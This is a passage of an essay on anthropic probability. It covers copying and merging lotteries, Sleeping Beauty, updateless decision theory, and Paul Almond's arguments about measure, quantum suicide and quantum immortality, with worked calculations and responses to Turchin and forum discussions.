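One commenter suggested skipping the merger and spending the prize on hardware that keeps the extra copies running in lockstep forever. Almond is not known to have discussed this version, but his rule implies that the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 for as long as the machines run. Bostrom's answer no longer applies, because the winners never lose their extra weight. Under Almond's rule, you should expect to win and remain a winner, even though your friends will watch you lose in all but one in a billion branches. Anyone who accepts his claim about redundancy, and lets it multiply the weight of a quantum branch, must therefore accept the psychic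 powers too.

Yudkowsky later moved some way towards a similar view. When asked in November 2013 whether his opinion of the trilemma had changed, he said he was coming to suspect, but was not yet convinced, that a computer made of twice as much material has "twice as much person inside". His reasons were that there is no exact point at which a flat computer being split in half becomes two separate processes, and that the rule would resemble how quantum probabilities behave. Christiano had used a similar example two years earlier. Yudkowsky added that this was not an update on the trilemma itself, and it doesn't stop the trick, because the winner can still buy more material.

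A commenter then asked whether there is more of a person in a mind whose signals are the positions of rods in a mechanical computer than in one scattered over fragmented memory in the cloud. Almond's theory tries to answer this question. Yudkowsky didn't know the answer. Another member objected that a program contains no "realness counter", so nothing in it could register that there was more of the person. Somebody else asked why, in that case, one copy should differ from none. Almond had already accepted a version of the conclusion that they don't differ, since he thought algorithms applied to no data at all still produce real objects.

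### Back to Sleeping Beauty

A later commenter pointed out that the lottery trick also works with sleep and amnesia instead of copying. The experimenters wake a loser once and a winner many times, which makes it the Sleeping Beauty problem with a very unfair coin. It might seem that anyone who counts copies in the ball case must also count wakings, and so give heads a probability of 1/3.

That doesn't follow. The ball case has only one possible world, which contains all billion and one copies. SSA therefore gives blue one chance in a billion and one, and SIA gives the same answer because no other possible world has a different number of copies. In Sleeping Beauty, the coin decides how many wakings occur. You can treat all the wakings within a world as equal and still disagree about whether to give more credence to a world with two wakings than to a world with one. Reducing Suffering makes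 the same distinction for theories of the multiverse, separating the assumption that you should be indifferent between copies you can't tell apart from the assumption that a theory is likelier if it implies more copies of you.

Suppose each waking has measure $m$. If measure only divides up the probability that a world already has, heads keeps its 1/2. If it can also raise the probability of a whole world, then

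$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\tfrac12 m}{\tfrac12 m + \tfrac12 (2m)} = \frac13.$$

Almond's advice to expect to be where you have more measure seems to match the second reading, although he is not known to have applied it to Beauty. Many-worlds would give him a more direct argument for 1/3. If the coin is quantum, both results occur and all three wakings exist, as the balls do, with equal measure. But the experimenters could replace the coin with an ordinary unknown fact, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even, and then only one of the two worlds would exist. It would be strange if Beauty's answer depended on which method they used.

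On the second reading, Almond's rule also makes the answer depend on hardware. If Beauty is a program, and the heads waking runs on two processors while each tails waking runs on one, then heads and tails each have a total weight of 2, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. SIA would still give 1/3 if it counted each waking as one observer, however many processors ran it.

The opposite policy is to let the copies share their branch's probability. A commenter on the trilemma proposed that your chance of winning stays at one in a billion, and that if you win you will also find yourself among a trillion copies. The trick then fails and Beauty answers 1/2, but her awkward result on learning that it is Monday becomes extreme in the sleep version of the lottery. Suppose the experimenters hold the draw only after the first waking, and wake a winner a trillion times in all. Someone who divides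 the winning probability evenly gives $10^{-9}/10^{12} = 10^{-21}$ to winning and being at the first waking. If the experimenters now reveal that this is the first waking, that person gives a probability of about $10^{-21}$ to winning a fair draw that hasn't happened yet, which is a trillion times too small.

Both policies are at least precise enough to compare. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), the mathematician M. T. Barlow describes such problems on a probability space that obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard rules of probability, and compares the main competing approaches within that framework.

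### Decisions instead of probabilities

Wei Dai had been thinking about copying and probability since at least September 1997, when he asked about it on the Extropians mailing list and Yudkowsky and Bostrom joined the discussion. By 2009 he had given up looking for the right probabilities. In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he argued that anticipation is an evolutionary adaptation that will become harmful once minds can copy and merge themselves. His alternative, updateless decision theory (UDT), does not use anticipation.

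Sleeping Beauty shows how this works. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay a price $p$ for a ticket that returns \$1 if the coin landed heads. On Sunday she works out what it would be worth to buy every time:

$$\tfrac12(1-p) - \tfrac12(2p) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac32 p.$$

This is positive if $p$ is below 1/3. If the experimenters honour only Monday's purchase, the value is $\tfrac12(1-p) - \tfrac12 p$, and she should buy at any price below 1/2. In both cases she needs only the probability that a fair coin lands heads and the rules for payment, not a separate probability for when she wakes. In the ball case, she would also have to decide whether a billion identical losses are a billion times as bad as one.

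Dai saw that this was the difficult part, because human preferences are largely about what we expect to experience and UDT requires them in another form. For example, if somebody is going to torture you in an hour, should you spend the hour making copies of yourself who will escape, so that you anticipate less torture? One idea was to resolve unclear cases by asking what evolution would favour, but Dai noted that the answer depends on which part of reality you examine. In worlds where the lottery numbers always happen to be the digits of pi, creatures who expect that will thrive. He wondered whether algorithmic complexity could define a natural measure over reality, which would bring back Almond's problem of choosing a language.

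Yudkowsky objected that UDT can guide your choices but can't predict what you will see, which he cared about. He imagined resolving to care only about future selves who see a quantum coin land heads, and then tossing the coin a hundred times. He would still expect to see tails about half the time. Someone replied that, by his own stipulation, the people who see tails are not him. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people who have made no such resolution keep seeing the ordinary frequencies in experiments.

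In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), Stuart Armstrong tries to replace anticipation with choices by asking whether he would give up a chocolate bar now for two later, instead of what he expects to see. The lottery is an ordinary one with million-to-one odds, and a winner again becomes a trillion temporary copies. He starts from his own intuitions: SIA is the right rule for probability, a hundred copies enjoying the same thing are no better than one, and each copy is selfish unless it is about to disappear, in which case it cares about whoever remains.

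Before the draw, Armstrong would not give up a bar so that the merged winner could have two, since his expected return is only two millionths of a bar. After the copying, but before he knows the result, he is almost certain under SIA that he has won, so he would give up a bar to receive two if he is a winner. The post puts his gain at about two bars, but it is about one after subtracting the bar he gives up. Once he knows that he has won, he will also give up a bar so that the merged copy can have two. These choices follow Bostrom's pattern. The earlier Armstrong would give up chocolate to stop the later ones from making a trade they will want to make, so someone could exploit the conflict to take chocolate from him. He concluded that his intuitions were "wrong, very wrong, terminally wrong".

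A more forgiving commenter compared the copies to someone with amnesia. The copies have the same values as before but no longer know whether they will survive, and people who lose knowledge sometimes make choices that their earlier selves would pay to prevent. Such losses are limited, whereas contradictory values could cost a person money indefinitely.

Armstrong could also avoid the conflict by valuing his copies the same way at every stage. If he always adds up their chocolate, the trade he rejected before the draw looks excellent, because giving up about one bar for a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion extra bars has an expected gain of about a million bars. If he always takes the average, the trade is bad, and the copies should refuse it even though nearly all of them are winners. Either policy protects him from exploitation, but he still has to choose between counting copies and ignoring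 them, now based on what he wants.

About twelve years after the original discussion, a reader asked Dai what he now thought of the puzzle. Someone, presumably Dai, replied that he knew of no significant progress. He had mostly stopped working on such problems, and thought it better to help secure a future in which people can keep working on them.

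## Quantum suicide and later citations of Almond

Quantum suicide, an older thought experiment than the anthropic trilemma, tries to steer experience by removing the losers rather than by adding copies of the winner, as the trilemma's lottery trick does. Almond wrote several essays on quantum suicide, and a member called Lightwave recommended one of them, *Civilization-Level Quantum Suicide* (2008), in steven0461's thread as "another fun read".

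Lightwave quoted two ideas from it. In "reality editing", a system monitors events and makes you cease to exist if they don't go as you wanted. Under many-worlds, events do go as you wanted in some branches, and you survive only in those, so you always seem to get your way. The second idea applies this to computing problems that take far too long to solve but whose answers are easy to check. A quantum device picks an answer at random, and you survive only in branches where the answer is right, or at least better than the last one, so to every survivor the computer seems impossibly fast.

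steven0461 replied that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this "anthropic computing". Another member, alvarojabril, thought of the people outside the scheme, who would see "elites constantly disappearing". In the version that gives the essay its title, a whole civilisation takes the gamble together, so nobody stays behind. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, a paper on surviving in a multiverse, reports that Almond also used this to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Turchin doubts the explanation, because it needs every civilisation to choose the same very risky course.

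Turchin takes the idea of surviving seriously, but he opens with a disclaimer against suicide and tells any reader considering it to seek professional help. Even in theory, the computer works only if it is almost perfectly reliable. A random 20-bit answer is right in one branch out of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. If the device spares the user after one wrong answer in a thousand, survivors with a wrong answer outweigh survivors with the right one by about 1,000 to 1.

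### Expecting to survive

Both ideas depend on the same inference. After the quantum event, some branches contain you and the rest don't. Nobody experiences being dead, so you will experience whatever comes next as a survivor. Therefore you should be certain that you will survive. People who accept this usually go on to accept quantum immortality, the claim that an observer always survives in some branch and so never experiences death.

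The last step swaps one probability for another. For the 20-bit answer,

$$P(\text{alive} \mid \text{I am having an experience}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{alive}) = 2^{-20}.$$

The first equation would also hold in a single world, where nobody takes it as a reason to expect to live. Many-worlds guarantees that some survivor exists, but the survivors have only about a millionth of the measure you had before, so if expectations should follow measure, you should expect to die.

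*Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004), a popular book on many-worlds, describes the reply that there are just as many versions of you as before, because there were infinitely many beforehand and infinity divided by 100 million is still infinity. But the same arithmetic makes the winners of an ordinary quantum lottery as numerous as the losers, and nobody should expect to win half the time, which is why measure is used instead of such counts.

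In Turchin's monetary version of the argument, Bob has a one-in-ten chance of winning \$1,000 and survives only if he wins. The prize is worth \$100 averaged over all branches, but \$1,000 averaged over only the branches in which Bob survives. A mother who needs the money for her child's treatment would reject the second figure, because in nine branches out of ten the child would have neither the treatment nor a mother. Turchin thinks that someone who cares only about their own experiences could accept it. Vladimir Nesov had made the opposing point on LessWrong, in a comment quoted in *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*. He wrote that the thought of everyone surviving in one of the worlds has intuitive appeal but corresponds to no term in an expected-utility calculation.

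Turchin also suggests that evidential decision theory favours quantum immortality, because only experiences that somebody has count under the theory. That would be a problem for Almond, who defended the theory. But evidential decision theory doesn't require anyone to ignore the branches in which they die. Taking Bob's gamble is strong evidence that most of a person's branches will end, and that person can count this as bad news.

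### Switching off the machines

In the 2009 thread, Almond likened quantum suicide to a case that needs no quantum mechanics, in which you know that you are running on a billion identical machines and that somebody is about to turn off 90% of them. He said that this "could then become an important issue for you".

loqi agreed that the cases looked similar but saw a difference in what remains afterwards. Quantum suicide leaves behind a world that you used to live in and no longer do. Turning off duplicates leaves no such world, because the remaining machines run exactly the same one. All that changes is that you could find fewer copies of yourself.

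Quantum suicide leaves people to mourn in the worlds where the person dies, which is a good reason for others to mind it more. It doesn't settle what a copy should think about its own prospects. The two cases match in measure, since six rounds of switching off 90% of the remaining machines would reduce a billion to 1,000, the same one-in-a-million share that survives the 20-bit computation. Almond stopped short of saying that a copy faces a 90% chance of death.

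Almond treated lost measure as a loss. Writing as PaulAlmond, he discussed a villain who makes a trillion nearly identical minds, compresses them into one file, and hopes that an AI consulting humanity's wishes will give each mind a vote. Almond answered that compressing a mind has an "existential cost". Picking one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, so if each bit halves a copy's measure, the trillion copies together have roughly the measure of one ordinary mind.

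In another comment, more directly relevant to the inference, Almond defended what he called the Principle of Modal Realism Equivalence. It holds that the probability that you are in a given situation should not depend on whether all possible worlds exist. Almond's example was being in a simulation. If the principle also covers quantum branches, a device that would probably kill you in a single world will probably kill you under many-worlds too.

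### Would surviving be evidence for many-worlds?

In two of the five essays that Turchin cites, Almond argues that someone who repeatedly survived quantum suicide would still have no reason to believe in many-worlds. The opposing argument is that after 20 rounds with even odds, a survivor is certain to exist under many-worlds, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of existing if there is a single world. Survival therefore seems to favour many-worlds by a million to one.

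According to Turchin, the 2010 essay's answer is that when the number of observers falls, so does the probability of being one of them. Turchin compares this to Sleeping Beauty with a quantum coin. Beauty wakes on Monday in both branches but on Tuesday in only one, so Tuesday has half of Monday's measure and is less likely. Turchin objects that someone who has just survived knows what time it is, so her probability isn't spread over earlier moments.

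A calculation that is not known to be Almond's shows how much depends on this. Let the reference class contain $N$ moments from before the experiment and one from after it, and let $q = 2^{-20}$. In a single world, the later moment exists with probability $q$ and is then one of $N+1$. Under many-worlds it always exists, but with measure $q$. The evidence of finding yourself there favours many-worlds by a factor of

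$$\frac{q/(N+q)}{q/(N+1)} = \frac{N+1}{N+q}.$$

If the reference class includes a lifetime of earlier moments, the factor is almost exactly 1 and survival provides almost no evidence, but if it includes no earlier moments, the factor is about a million. The choice depends on whether you could have been at some other moment, which is the same reference class problem that SSA faces elsewhere. Knowing the time doesn't settle it, because the calculation already assumes that you know the time.

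The physicist Jacques Mallah widens the class to include other people. If 200 people out of 10 billion try one round, about 100 survive, and the chance of being one of them is 100 in 10 billion whether or not other branches exist. Turchin replies that 20 rounds would normally leave no survivors among the 200. He puts the chance of any surviving at 1 in 4,096 (it is closer to 1 in 5,200), so he thinks that finding survivors would suggest a much larger reality. But this should not persuade an onlooker, because the chance that the onlooker's own branch contains a survivor is the same whether or not other branches exist.

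The philosopher David Papineau reaches Almond's conclusion without the reference class. He holds that a survivor learns that *she* survived, not just that somebody did, and that her own survival was no likelier under many-worlds. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a 2025 philosophy paper that does not cite Almond, argues that this answer has significant drawbacks. It resembles an objection to using a multiverse to explain why physical constants suit life. According to that objection, other universes make it likelier that some universe is habitable, but not that this one is. The paper notes that Papineau has been sympathetic to such multiverse explanations. His answer also requires a fact, beyond memory and psychological continuity, about which future person is really her, because without one "I am the survivor" is a tautology.

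Almond's approach avoids the second problem because it weighs moments and doesn't depend on which successor is the true one. However, it requires a justification for the reference class.

### Is a lost branch a death?

Turchin lists Almond among the writers who felt obliged to disprove quantum immortality, and reports a separate argument Almond made in 2011 about inconsistency. (Turchin seems to have swapped the labels of the two 2011 essays.) Everyone agrees that an observer's death is coherent if there is only one world, but believers in quantum immortality say it becomes impossible once other branches exist. Almond found this step illogical, because if death can happen in a small world, it can happen in one branch of a large one.

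Turchin answers that this depends on personal identity. If a person is only information, the number of copies doesn't matter, and the person survives as long as an exact duplicate exists elsewhere. If identity is tied to measure, losing most of it might be a kind of death. He adds that being absent from Mars doesn't make him dead there, and that if every branch without him counted as a death, he would be dying in millions of ways each second. The comparison is weak, because the branches where he dies in quantum suicide contained him until the device went off.

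Turchin also replies to the loss of measure by arguing that minds can merge. If two people differ in a single memory and both forget it, they become the same person, with twice the measure. A dying mind gets simpler, so it merges with more and more others. Forgetting one kilobit would multiply measure by about $10^{300}$, enough to make up for 1,000 rounds at even odds. Turchin notes that people could then increase their measure by destroying their own memories, which he calls absurd. He also doubts that timelines merge this way in quantum mechanics.

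The dispute also affects practical choices, such as whether to sign up for cryonics. Turchin supposes that cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working and that a person's chance of reaching 2100 without it is one in a million. Cryonics would then have worked in nearly all the branches in which a customer reaches 2100. Because he gives immortality in a multiverse a probability of about one half, he concludes that signing up raises the subjective chance of success to 50%. Anyone who counts lost measure would leave it at 0.1%. Turchin credits Almond with the term "low measure marginalization" for a less pleasant consequence of Turchin's reasoning, which is that once normal survival becomes improbable enough, bizarre ways of surviving account for most of the survival that remains.

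According to the 2025 paper, formal arguments cannot settle what to expect. The paper considers only deaths that come without warning, and it separates the question of what will happen across all branches from the question of what one's living successors will experience. The standard rule for quantum probabilities answers the first question. According to the paper, which of the two should matter to a selfish person is a matter of values, unless one accepts extra facts about identity or about which values are rational.

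In favour of the second question, the paper imagines fusion reactors that, according to the best physics, should destroy the world within minutes, yet people have run them for over twenty years. Many are terrified at first, but the fear fades, and later generations come to expect survival. This is a plausible account of how people would adapt, but it is weaker as support for their belief that they will survive, because the story can follow only survivors.

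An example from forum discussions of AI risk shows how much the two questions can differ. *Quantum Immortality* describes someone who cares only about looking wise to future generations and must decide whether to side publicly with people who predict that AI will kill everyone. If the prediction is right, future generations will exist only in lucky branches. Suppose it has an even chance of being right and that, if it is, humanity survives in 1% of branches. The branches where siding with the predictors looks wise then have a total measure of 0.005, against 0.5 for those where it looks foolish. Someone who treats survival as certain considers the two outcomes equally likely.

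### Resurrection by random numbers

*Many-Worlds Assisted Mind Uploading* (2006), the oldest of the essays in *Forever and Again*, is only indirectly connected with anthropics. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin calls its idea "Almond's universal resurrection machine". In the essay, a technician who has lost the file containing somebody's brain scan writes a program that fills an empty file with ones and zeros from quantum events. Under the many-worlds interpretation, every possible file appears in some branch, including the lost one.

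Turchin sees four problems. He estimates that the right mind gets only about $2^{-10^{15}}$ of the measure. Most of the other files contain gibberish or minds unsuited to our world. Damaged versions of the person far outnumber the correct one, and might suffer. Finally, as the LessWrong member MakoYass pointed out, real memories, skills and personalities fit together because somebody lived a life, and independent random bits would not.

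He illustrates his repairs with the example of Bob, who wants his dead friend John Smith back but remembers only "John S" of the name. If the machine picks random characters, fewer than one result in $10^{30}$ has the right name. If it starts from a general model of a human mind, it picks from real names, and about one in $10^{10}$ does. Bob's memories can narrow the choice to Smith or Simpson, and a quantum coin decides between them. The last repair puts the randomness into a simulated life instead of the finished mind, so that the memories are consistent with each other.

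With two possible names left, John Smith still has only half his original measure. Turchin recovers the other half by assuming a second universe where Bob's friend was John Simpson. If both Bobs toss the coin, each friend returns with a measure of one half in each universe, for a total of one. The sum is right, but Bob's coin has no effect on the other universe, so he can count on the other Bob to do the same only by evidential reasoning of the sort Almond defended. For a mind with gigabytes missing, that reasoning would have to hold across about $10^{10^9}$ machines.

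### The archived essays

Almond's site went offline in 2013, according to a comment Brian Tomasik posted in steven0461's thread about six years after the thread began. Tomasik hoped the site would return and linked to copies at the Internet Archive. The list at Reducing Suffering calls several of the essays "ingeniously creative", notes some disagreement, and says they should not be lost. Most of the essays survive in copies from around 2012 or earlier, but the Archive missed a few.

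Seven of Almond's essays are under the heading of quantum suicide. Three of those share the subtitle "Assuming you will survive quantum suicide may be simplistic", and an essay on mind uploading, *Why don't you turn into a house plant and die?*, contains the same warning. RationalWiki's article *Quantum suicide* uses the lost-measure objection to dismiss quantum immortality and lists two of Almond's essays as further reading. Turchin's references to Almond in *Forever and Again* all lead to archived copies.
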